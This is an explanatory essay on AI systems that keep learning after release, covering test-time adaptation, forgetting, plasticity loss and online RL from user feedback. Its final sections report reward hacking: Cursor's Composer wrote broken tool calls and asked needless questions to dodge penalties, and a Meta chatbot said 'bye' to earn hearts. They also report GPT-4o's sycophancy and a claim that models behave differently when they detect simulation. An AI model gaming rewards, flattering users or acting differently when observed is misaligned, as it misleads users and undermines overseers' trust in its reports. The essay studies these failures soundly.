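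A fixed teacher also limits how much the learner improves. Over 20 passes, CoTTA reached 52.8% with its usual averaged teacher and only 35.4% with a fixed one. But a version of CoTTA with an even slower average, which was ahead after 20 passes, fell well below the fixed teacher by 100. A developer who knew how long the system would run could choose the teacher to suit, but usually nobody knows. RDumb, by then three years old, still had the best average accuracy in the researchers' main comparison at the usual batch size.

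### Small batches, sorted batches and hostile pictures

CoTTA scored 52.8% with batches of 64 pictures but only 3.8% with batches of 10. The version with a fixed teacher scored 27.6% with batches of 10. A mean over 10 pictures is a noisier estimate than a mean over 64, and smaller batches also mean more updates for the same number of pictures.

A batch's contents matter as much as its size. Suppose an internal measurement is usually 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else. In a batch that is half dogs, the mean is 5, so dogs stand out by 3. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 8, and subtracting it removes the difference that identified them as dogs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured the effect on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Recomputing μ and σ, and averaging the answers for each picture and its mirror image,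 worked well when the pictures came in mixed order. When they came sorted by category, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. No weights had changed, so the drop could not have come from errors building up. A security camera that sees mostly cars by day and foxes by night would deliver pictures in a similar order.

Hostile pictures can fool a frozen classifier, but if a classifier adjusts itself to the pictures it receives, they can also make it less accurate on everyone else's. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, tested eight methods that adapt CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions. When they mixed hostile pictures into the stream, five of the eight methods lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on the innocent pictures, and two of those five ended up slightly less accurate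 than unadapted CLIP. On satellite images, one method's accuracy fell from 35.8% to 14.8%. The researchers designed the hostile pictures to fool the frozen model, so an attack aimed at the adaptation itself could well do more damage.

### Preparing the classifier before release

The alternative is to vary the training pictures so that the classifier learns to ignore corruption, and then keep it fixed. AugMix, one of the two training methods that Tent beat in 2020, mixes several altered versions of each picture. The other adds noise chosen to confuse the classifier as much as possible. Because the classifier doesn't change during use, it cannot collapse, the order of the pictures doesn't affect its answers, and a test before release measures the same system that people will use.

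The weakness is that somebody has to choose the alterations. Tent did better than the noise-trained classifier on every type of corruption except noise.

A frozen model is also faster. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) sent batches as fast as an unchanged ResNet-50 could process them and counted any batch the classifier didn't get to as wrong. Tent took about two and a half times as long per batch, so it handled only 41% of them. It classified 40.3% of the images in those batches correctly, or 16.6% of all images, compared with 18.2% for the frozen model. Recomputing only μ and σ took almost no extra time and gave 30.8% accuracy. When the time between batches was four times as long, the methods ranked nearly the same as they did without time limits. So the slower methods suit a photo archive better than a moving vehicle.

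Developers can combine a better starting model with adaptation. Press and colleagues tested nine networks on their medium stream, some of them trained to handle corruption. The best scored 47.8% frozen, while ResNet-50 reached 38.9% with RDumb, so a better starting model helped more than adaptation did. Adding RDumb raised the best network's score to 58.4%. The combination was less reliable on the hard stream, where RDumb did not improve one network and made another slightly worse.

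Sheng and colleagues found that adaptation helped CLIP less. They tested six methods that adapt to one picture at a time on a version of CLIP trained to resist pictures altered to fool it. Five of the six lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Most methods that learn from the whole stream of pictures raised that accuracy, by up to five percentage points.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

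CLIP and similar vision-language models have seen far more varied pictures in training than the classifiers of 2020, but corruption still hurts them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods and found none that was best across the board:

| Method | Corrupted pictures | Sketches and other natural changes | Fine distinctions, such as pet breeds |
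|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 25.5% | 57.2% | 63.8% |
| Tent | 26.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| DeYO | 35.0% | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| TPS | 27.4% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| OnZeta | 29.4% | 59.9% | 69.4% |

DeYO is a more selective version of Tent that adjusts the same normalisation layers. This suits corrupted pictures because noise and blur distort the statistics those layers handle. TPS learns a small correction to CLIP's representation of each written description. OnZeta changes no weights and instead keeps running statistics about the stream. A developer has to know what kind of change is coming to choose well among these methods, even though adapting in use was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

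Classifiers that adjust themselves can still collapse. One method normally resets CLIP after every picture. When Huang and colleagues removed this reset, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and ended near 3%. Keeping the weights fixed does not guarantee good accuracy either. A method that updates only stored statistics scored 3.9% on corrupted pictures, far below unadapted CLIP.

Streams of pictures sorted by category look more manageable than they did. Most of the CLIP methods stayed close to the unadapted model on these streams, and MOON, which is designed for them, used the order as a clue and reached 71.0% in the most extreme case. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes another method of this type, StatA, and reports an average gain of 5.4 points for one version of CLIP when batches contained a medium number of categories. With a very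 high number, the gain was 3.1 points, and accuracy on aircraft and pets fell by 2.2 points.

Adaptation can also raise accuracy while making a model's confidence less reliable. Sheng and colleagues checked calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For one version of CLIP, the average gap between the two was 5.7 points on tasks that require fine distinctions. The most accurate adaptation method raised accuracy from 55.8% to 59.4% but widened the gap to 32.2 points. This is a serious problem in a system that hands over to a person when it is unsure. If its confidence rises much faster than its accuracy, it will hand over less often while making nearly as many mistakes.

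Zhang and colleagues restore some of the missing error signal by asking people to label a few pictures, then use the labels to decide whether to adapt to each batch. On the sorted stream, where accuracy had fallen to 22.6%, this method reached 51.3%, marginally better than never adapting. On CIFAR-10-C, where adapting is nearly always right, it reached 79.3%, against 79.7% for adapting every time. The method loses little accuracy when adapting works and avoids a large loss when it doesn't, but it needs someone to label pictures while the system is running.

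## Neural networks trained on one task after another

Image classifiers that adapt in use seldom receive the correct answers. Even a network that does receive them can deteriorate as it learns one task after another. It may lose earlier abilities when it learns something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or it may lose plasticity, the ability to learn. A developer who wants a network to keep learning after release has to prevent both, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

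### How learning B erases A

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on the same pictures with their pixels shuffled, using the same shuffle for every picture. The second task was exactly as hard as the first but needed a different solution. As soon as training on the second task began, errors on the first climbed steeply. This training changes any weight when doing so lowers the loss on the second task, and that loss does not measure performance on the first.

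Forgetting does not occur if developers mix examples of both tasks during training, because each change to the weights then has to suit both. Replay applies this idea by storing old examples and reusing them in later training. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) found that, on a set of engineering problems, replay was comparable to retraining the whole model. The drawback of replay is that the storage it needs grows with the number of tasks.

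Developers can also freeze the old network and train extra weights or a separate network for the new task, which leaves the old abilities unchanged. A common version for language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. With separate components for each task, the system also needs a way to recognise which task it has been given.

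Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, keeps one network and stores no old examples. While the network learns B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ is the full set of weights and L_B is the loss on task B alone. θᵢ is one weight, and θ*_A,i is its value when training on A ended. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

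A made-up example with two weights shows why the springs need different stiffness. Both weights are 0 after task A. Task B's loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 10)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 10. Task A is a hundred times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1, and λ is 1.

| Penalty | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum (B needs 10) | Rise in the loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
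| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 126 |
| Equal springs of stiffness 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10 |
| EWC | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 4 |

Holding every weight equally strongly to its value after task A protects A fairly well but leaves task B mostly unlearned, as also happened with the shuffled digits. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learns B by changing the weight that A hardly uses. This depends on the network having such weights.

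In a harder test, an agent learned ten Atari games in turn, with a maximum score of 10 for playing all of them at human level or better. Its total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but with EWC it learned to play several games. The agent also replayed recent experience of each game and had a few weights reserved for each, so it combined all three remedies. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original and found that EWC clearly reduces forgetting but makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

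All these methods assume that the old answers are still right. If the answer to x = 10 has changed from 20 to 30, replaying an example with the answer 20 trains the network on a wrong answer, and a constraint that holds the network at 20 delays the correction. So someone has to know whether new data adds a task or replaces an old answer.

### What a forgetting score can miss

Large language models forget too. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model trained on five domains in sequence ended 6.16 points below one trained on all five together. Joint training with the same number of steps was still about 6 points better, so most of the gap came from training in sequence. Adding replay, a recovery stage at the end, or both raised the score by between 3.8 and 6.3 points. The largest gain was only 3.2 points on an average that gave balanced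 weight to safety, including whether the model still answered harmless requests.

The usual measure of forgetting compares a network's performance on a task at the end of the sequence with its performance just after learning that task, so it misses damage done during the learning. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to the software that plans a car's path, reports an example. When the planners drove in simulation, their score changed by only −0.007 after they had learned each group of scenarios, so there was no detectable forgetting. But they scored 0.135 lower than the planner the researchers had started with, and much of that drop occurred in the first update.

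Individual outcomes also changed more than the averages did. In the main run, an update changed the outcome from success to failure or the reverse on 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was meant to improve, while their overall success rate fell by at most 6 percentage points. A passenger gets no benefit from an improvement elsewhere if the system now fails at their usual junction. A developer therefore needs to compare each update, case by case, with both the original system and the previous version.

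### Two thousand tasks

Loss of plasticity takes longer to appear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned the ImageNet picture collection into a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. A network might learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score.

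An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The later figure is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Smaller learning steps delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and many other designs and settings produced the same pattern.

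The researchers also compared continued training with starting afresh. They taught a network five categories of picture, then added five more at a time up to 100, and kept training it on the old ones. Up to 40 categories, the network did better than a new one trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by 100 it was 5% less accurate than the new one.

The most extreme result came from a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor whose friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. A copy frozen at about 3 million steps would have kept walking. Although the floor stayed the same, the data the network learned from changed as the robot's behaviour changed.

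### Why more updates can leave less ability to learn

Inside the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, meaning that they produced almost no output, and others had become near copies of one another. In many networks, a unit with input x computes

h = max(0, wx + b)

If training pushes wx + b below zero for every input, h is always 0. A small change to w or b then doesn't affect h, so the gradient that training uses to adjust them is also zero. The unit stays off unless its inputs change enough to turn it back on. Any large update can turn a unit off, but ordinary training has no step for turning it back on, so dead units tend to accumulate.

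Duplicate units cause a similar problem. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they remain copies and the network effectively has one unit fewer. Large weights can also slow learning. In a network with normalisation layers, often only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.

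None of this has to hurt performance on the current task. The loss measures only how well the network does now, not how easily it could learn something else. At the start of training, random weights give a network many different units to build on, and each task uses up some of that variety, which ordinary training never replaces.

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues proposed as a remedy, replaces it a little at a time. After each update, the method revises a running score for every hidden unit:

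u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the sizes of its outgoing weights. A low score means the unit contributes little to the next layer. Every so often, the method takes the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. A new unit therefore starts with the lowest possible score, and the method protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, this comes to about one unit every 200 updates.

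The method stopped the decline on the paired pictures and removed it in the test with 100 categories. It also kept the robot walking when combined with slight pressure towards small weights. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random component besides gradient descent. Their results are a little less clear-cut, because pressure towards small weights was enough to keep the network improving for 5,000 tasks on the paired pictures without added randomness. That pressure was not enough by itself on the other two tests, so the conclusion holds better for harder problems.

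### From 5 million to 314 million parameters

Those networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues said a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested models of modern design with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with English. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to measure how fast it learned, then discarded the copy.

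At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower at it, the smallest after a single cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after seven. The effect was small, a matter of a few per cent at most sizes, and far from the robot's collapse. The onset followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token tasks before learning slows. A model seven times as large lasts only five times as long.

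For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) had found a threshold close to this in ordinary pretraining. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, it found that billion-parameter models responded less well to later fine-tuning once they had trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at that point. For the larger models, the formula predicts the onset of decline at about 9 trillion tokens.

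The paper's answer to the question in its title is no, because greater size delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The delay may still be long enough in practice. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives about 80 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates to a model 300 times larger than any the researchers tested. A developer who replaces models every year might never reach the limit, but one who planned to keep training the same weights for decades might.

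Models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model lost it after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. No internal sign tracked the decline in every model. In one model, over 95% of the units in a single layer were dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model got steadily worse with no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle, so counting dormant units is not a reliable way to measure remaining plasticity.

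Resetting weights also works less reliably for language models than for the classifiers in the RDumb experiments. *FIRE* (2026) found that the harm from erasing everything a language model had learned outweighed the benefit of restored plasticity, and that partial reinitialisation worked better.

### A world larger than the learner

Despite this difficulty, Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, and Khurram Javed have offered a reason to want learning in use. Their big world hypothesis holds that the world is always much larger than an agent's model of it. If so, no amount of training before release can prepare the agent for everything, and the best use of its limited capacity is to keep fitting it to whatever the agent is dealing with now.

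The argument can hold even if the world never changes. Suppose a robot moves between rooms where the right answer is 20 and rooms where it is 30, and it can store only one number. As in the earlier example, relearning the answer each time the kind of room changes beats always answering 25, provided the robot gives more than two answers between changes. A robot that could store both numbers and recognise the rooms would not need to keep relearning them.

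*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the environment it has to predict, so building a larger agent does not remove the constraints the environment places on it. This supports the big world hypothesis in general, but does not show how much an agent would lose if it stopped learning on a particular job. For many jobs the loss may be trivial.

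Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a formal definition. They treat an agent λ as a function from its history h (everything it has done and observed) to its next action. The designer picks a set of base agents, for instance every possible setting of a network's weights. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history h that could really occur, there is one base agent b such that

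λ(hh′) = b(hh′)

for every possible continuation h′. In other words, it behaves like b for ever after. A continual learner never settles in this way, and a problem calls for continual learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

In the example of 20 and 30, the learner that adopts the latest reading is a continual learner if the base agents are "always 20" and "always 30" and the truth keeps switching. If the truth changes only once, the learner settles on 30 and stops searching. If the designer also counts "adopt the latest reading" as a base agent, the learner never searches at all, because it is already one of the base agents. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as searching through infinitely many different sets, so whether it counts as a continual learner always depends on the chosen set. The definition doesn't require weights to change, so a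 frozen language model that responds differently as its context grows can qualify.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that engineers do the learning for them by collecting new data and rebuilding the model. A bigger training set cannot remove the mismatch between training data and real conditions, because there are always more rare cases and the world keeps changing. They propose an agent with one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third, System M, that controls what the agent attends to and which kind of learning it uses.

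"Essentially nothing" is too strong if it covers learning within a session, since models with fixed weights have worked out ARC-AGI-3's games. It is accurate about what remains after the session. The proposal would also still require foresight, but in the design of the simulations. According to The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, System M would evolve over millions of simulated lifetimes and stay fixed within each one. It would then be a fixed rule for deciding when to learn, and could fail in circumstances unlike any in the simulations.

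### Retraining on a schedule

Dohare and colleagues describe the usual practice, which Dupoux and colleagues criticise, as discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. This avoids both failures, since the old data prevents forgetting and the new network starts with its plasticity intact. Engineers can also test the new network before anyone depends on it and keep the old version in case the new one fails. Transformer adds that freezing a model's weights prevents users from making it racist or, with enough updates, gradually undoing its initial training.

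The price is expense and delay. Suppose retraining costs R, and the daily harm from an outdated model grows by d each day. Retraining every T days then costs, per day on average,

R/T + dT/2

which is lowest at T = √(2R/d). If R is $50,000 and d is $1,000, the best interval is 10 days. If R is $5 million, it is 100 days, and the model is on average 50 days out of date. Continual learning looks most attractive where retraining is expensive and conditions drift fast. The formula assumes steady drift, however, and a sudden change on the second day of a 100-day interval would go uncorrected for 98 days unless somebody noticed it.

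In the meantime, a model can get new information more cheaply by looking it up in a database or reading it in its context window. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in the publication Transformer, argues that larger systems of this kind will end up indistinguishable from human learners. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen but adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when it encounters something surprising.

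Continuous learning suits some systems. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and ventilation controller whose forecasting model, with about 14,000 parameters per group of units, updates in every cycle. The model has the advantage of soon receiving the correct value for each forecast without anyone having to supply it. Five checks protect the weights from missing readings, out-of-range values, invalid numbers, oversized updates, and faults in saving or loading the model. A false but plausible reading would still get through, but the limit on update size restricts how far it can move the weights.

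### Twenty-five products at Bosch

Factories suit continual learning because their products and machines change often and sensors record the results. But they cannot always keep the data that replay or retraining would need, for reasons that Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) list in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* as the data's volume, governance rules and the limits of factory systems. Their method recovers approximate old examples from the network itself. Training tends to push a classifier towards weights that separate the categories by the widest possible margin, so the method can work backwards from the weights to examples that could have produced them. The network then trains on these reconstructions along with the new data. The researchers report large gains on public data sets and on predicting machine faults in a precision-machining process at the engineering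 company Bosch. If governance rules forbid storing the data, however, a network that can regenerate it may raise the same objection.

Another 2026 study of predictive maintenance at Bosch covered 25 product configurations over five years and reported cost indicators more than 40% below those of the baselines. Costs are a better test here than accuracy, because a missed fault and an unnecessary stoppage cost a factory different amounts. Five years is also long enough to include real changes in production, which a benchmark has to imitate by presenting data sets one after another.

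This strongly supports learning through foreseeable change. A manufacturer knows that new configurations will come, and usually when. Earlier changeovers show how the data shifts, so engineers can test learning methods on them before choosing one. They can check a forecast against the machine's later condition. They also know what the system needs to preserve, since the factory may go back to an old product.

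An unforeseen change removes these advantages, because nobody announces it and past changes may be poor guides to it. Standard tests of continual learning seldom cover such changes. Dohare and colleagues reset the network's output layer each time it moved to a new pair of pictures, and acknowledged that this gave it privileged information about when the task had changed. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defects in manufactured goods, found that results depend on the order in which tasks arrive, which a factory can partly plan but an accident can disrupt. The benchmark leaves out new inspection hardware and changing quality standards. When a standard changes, a part that was once acceptable can count as defective, and a network that has preserved its old answers will keep letting it through.

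## Chatbots and coding models retrained on their users' reactions

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants judge their models by users' reactions, a less direct signal than a factory gets when a machine it expected to fail either fails or keeps running. A user keeps a piece of code or deletes it, presses thumbs-up, or writes an annoyed reply. Companies can collect huge numbers of these reactions at almost no cost, and some use them to change a model's weights. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in 2025, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has done it several times a day.

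### A new version every five hours

Cursor began with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

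0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays only when p is above 25%. Training makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and actions that earned a negative one less likely. The calculation holds only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to put each version in front of users before it can compute the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

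Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post of March 2026, describe a similar cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's software converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training program works out from the rewards how to adjust all the weights.
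4. The new version takes a set of tests. One is CursorBench, which Cursor compiled from real requests by its own engineers and researchers, with hand-picked solutions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Training on real users' reactions is attractive because engineers can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than they can simulate the programmer. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano adds that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in the simulation.

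Live training has its own drawbacks. A simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a user's request gets only one, so the live signal is noisier. A bad version also harms real customers. And the model has to be good before live training can start, because people abandon a poor one and give no feedback. Cursor therefore still teaches Composer most of its skills in simulation.

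Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. For example, if 70% of edits had stayed before and the 2.28% rise is relative, 71.6% would stay afterwards. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or sample sizes.

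They also do not report how many edits each version made, so a higher rate could come with fewer lasting edits. Suppose a model makes 60 easy edits, of which 90% last, and 40 risky ones, of which 50% last, so that 74 of the 100 last. If it stops attempting the risky ones, the rate rises from 74% to 90%, but the number of lasting edits drops from 74 to 54. Tab's figures are more convincing because they include both the rate and the number of suggestions.

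### Broken tool calls and too many questions

At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short instruction that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. A real attempt with probability p of success then earns 2p − 1 on average, while a discarded example earns 0, so a broken call is better whenever p is below one half. Although discarded examples teach nothing directly, the share of broken calls could grow because training kept making real attempts at hard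 tasks less likely and never did the same to broken calls. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor could not penalise every question, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward set no limit beyond which another question scored worse than an edit. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they have not published the new formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rewarding appropriate questions and penalising excessive ones, which would supply the missing limit. It treats reward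 hacking as inevitable, and gives the example of an office assistant that creates an empty spreadsheet to pass a check that the file exists.

Tab's reward is also 0 when the model does nothing. The designers chose that zero, and it trained the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be a nuisance. Composer's zero came from a gap in the data processing, but the learning rule applies to both in the same way.

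### Would real users notice?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can target any step from data collection to reward. They argue, though, that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will not put up with it, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw to fix. As they state, the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, in which case raising it makes the model better.

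That condition fails in both of these cases, because a reward that captured what users wanted would not have rewarded broken tool calls or needless questions. Jackson and colleagues also don't credit users with finding either hack. Staff caught the needless questions by watching the editing rate, which they could also have done in a simulation. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5 later hacked its rewards on synthetic tasks and that Cursor found this with monitoring tools.

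The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, defends live feedback on similar grounds. It argues that real reactions are less open to hacking than a reward model, a second network trained to predict them. In an A/B test, training on real reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. But the feedback signal took account of viewing time, so longer viewing is weak evidence that the hacking had stopped.

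A better test is a hack that users don't mind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions as well as scores for helpfulness and safety. They had reason to trust hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They then gave each version to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

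| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. The researchers found the problem by reading replies. They couldn't have detected it from the live score, because this version also received the most hearts. In their summary, they claim up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score of the version that gained 28% fell by 16%.

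Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. The signal would be the same whether the users who received the other messages were delighted or irritated.

Before this training, the reward model had seemed excellent because its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why a good fit is not enough. Suppose a useful answer is worth 6 to the user and the reward model predicts 6, while a cheerful early goodbye is worth 4 and the model predicts 7. As long as the chatbot seldom says goodbye too early, the error hardly affects the average prediction. Training the chatbot to maximize predicted reward then produces more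 of these goodbyes, which makes the predictions unreliable.

So Cursor is right about hacks that get in users' way, provided someone is looking at the complaints. Programmers are probably also better judges than people chatting, because they can easily tell when code doesn't run. But an unnoticed security hole can stay in a project for years, and the edit that introduced it would count as a success.

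### Five days in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

The shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little regard for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and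 fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Automated evaluations of the new model looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impression, which it later called the wrong decision.

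An A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured approval, including thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model to get better thumbs ratings. A model could therefore pass the test by flattering users. The testers' vague unease was more informative, since it was the only evidence that didn't come from the same source as the reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers.

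### Going back to the old weights

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Its staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. The change took effect quickly because it did not alter the model's weights, and it reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

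The rollback was a fairly good recovery. OpenAI had kept a version it knew to be better, and the world had not changed, so the old weights still worked. Rollback would be much less useful if conditions had changed so that the old version no longer worked. It also could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

Restoring a model's earlier weights does not fix the reward that made it worse. If OpenAI had resumed training from the old version with the same mixture of signals, the model would probably have learned the same flattery again. Cursor's engineers instead fixed the reward, after which further training could correct the model. A thorough recovery requires both restoring the weights and fixing the reward. OpenAI accordingly said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even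 when A/B results are good.

A faster cycle lets Cursor release a repaired model the same day, but it also makes gradual decline harder to detect. About five days passed between the start of OpenAI's release and the end of its rollback, enough time for 24 versions at five hours each. If each version were 1% worse than the last in some respect, every drop could pass as insignificant, yet the 24th version would be 21% worse than the starting point. The pre-release tests therefore have to include a comparison with a fixed older version, as with the driving software that lost little at each step. The tests also have to stay out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor admits that the training data for that later model accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

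### Approval is a poor guide to what is new

Both models successfully learned from their new data. GPT-4o became more agreeable because agreeable answers earned better ratings, and Composer made broken tool calls because they let it avoid penalties. In the terms used for the learner that moved from 20 to 30, these changes were updates but not adaptations. Composer's broken tool calls, for example, were not a response to any change in programming.

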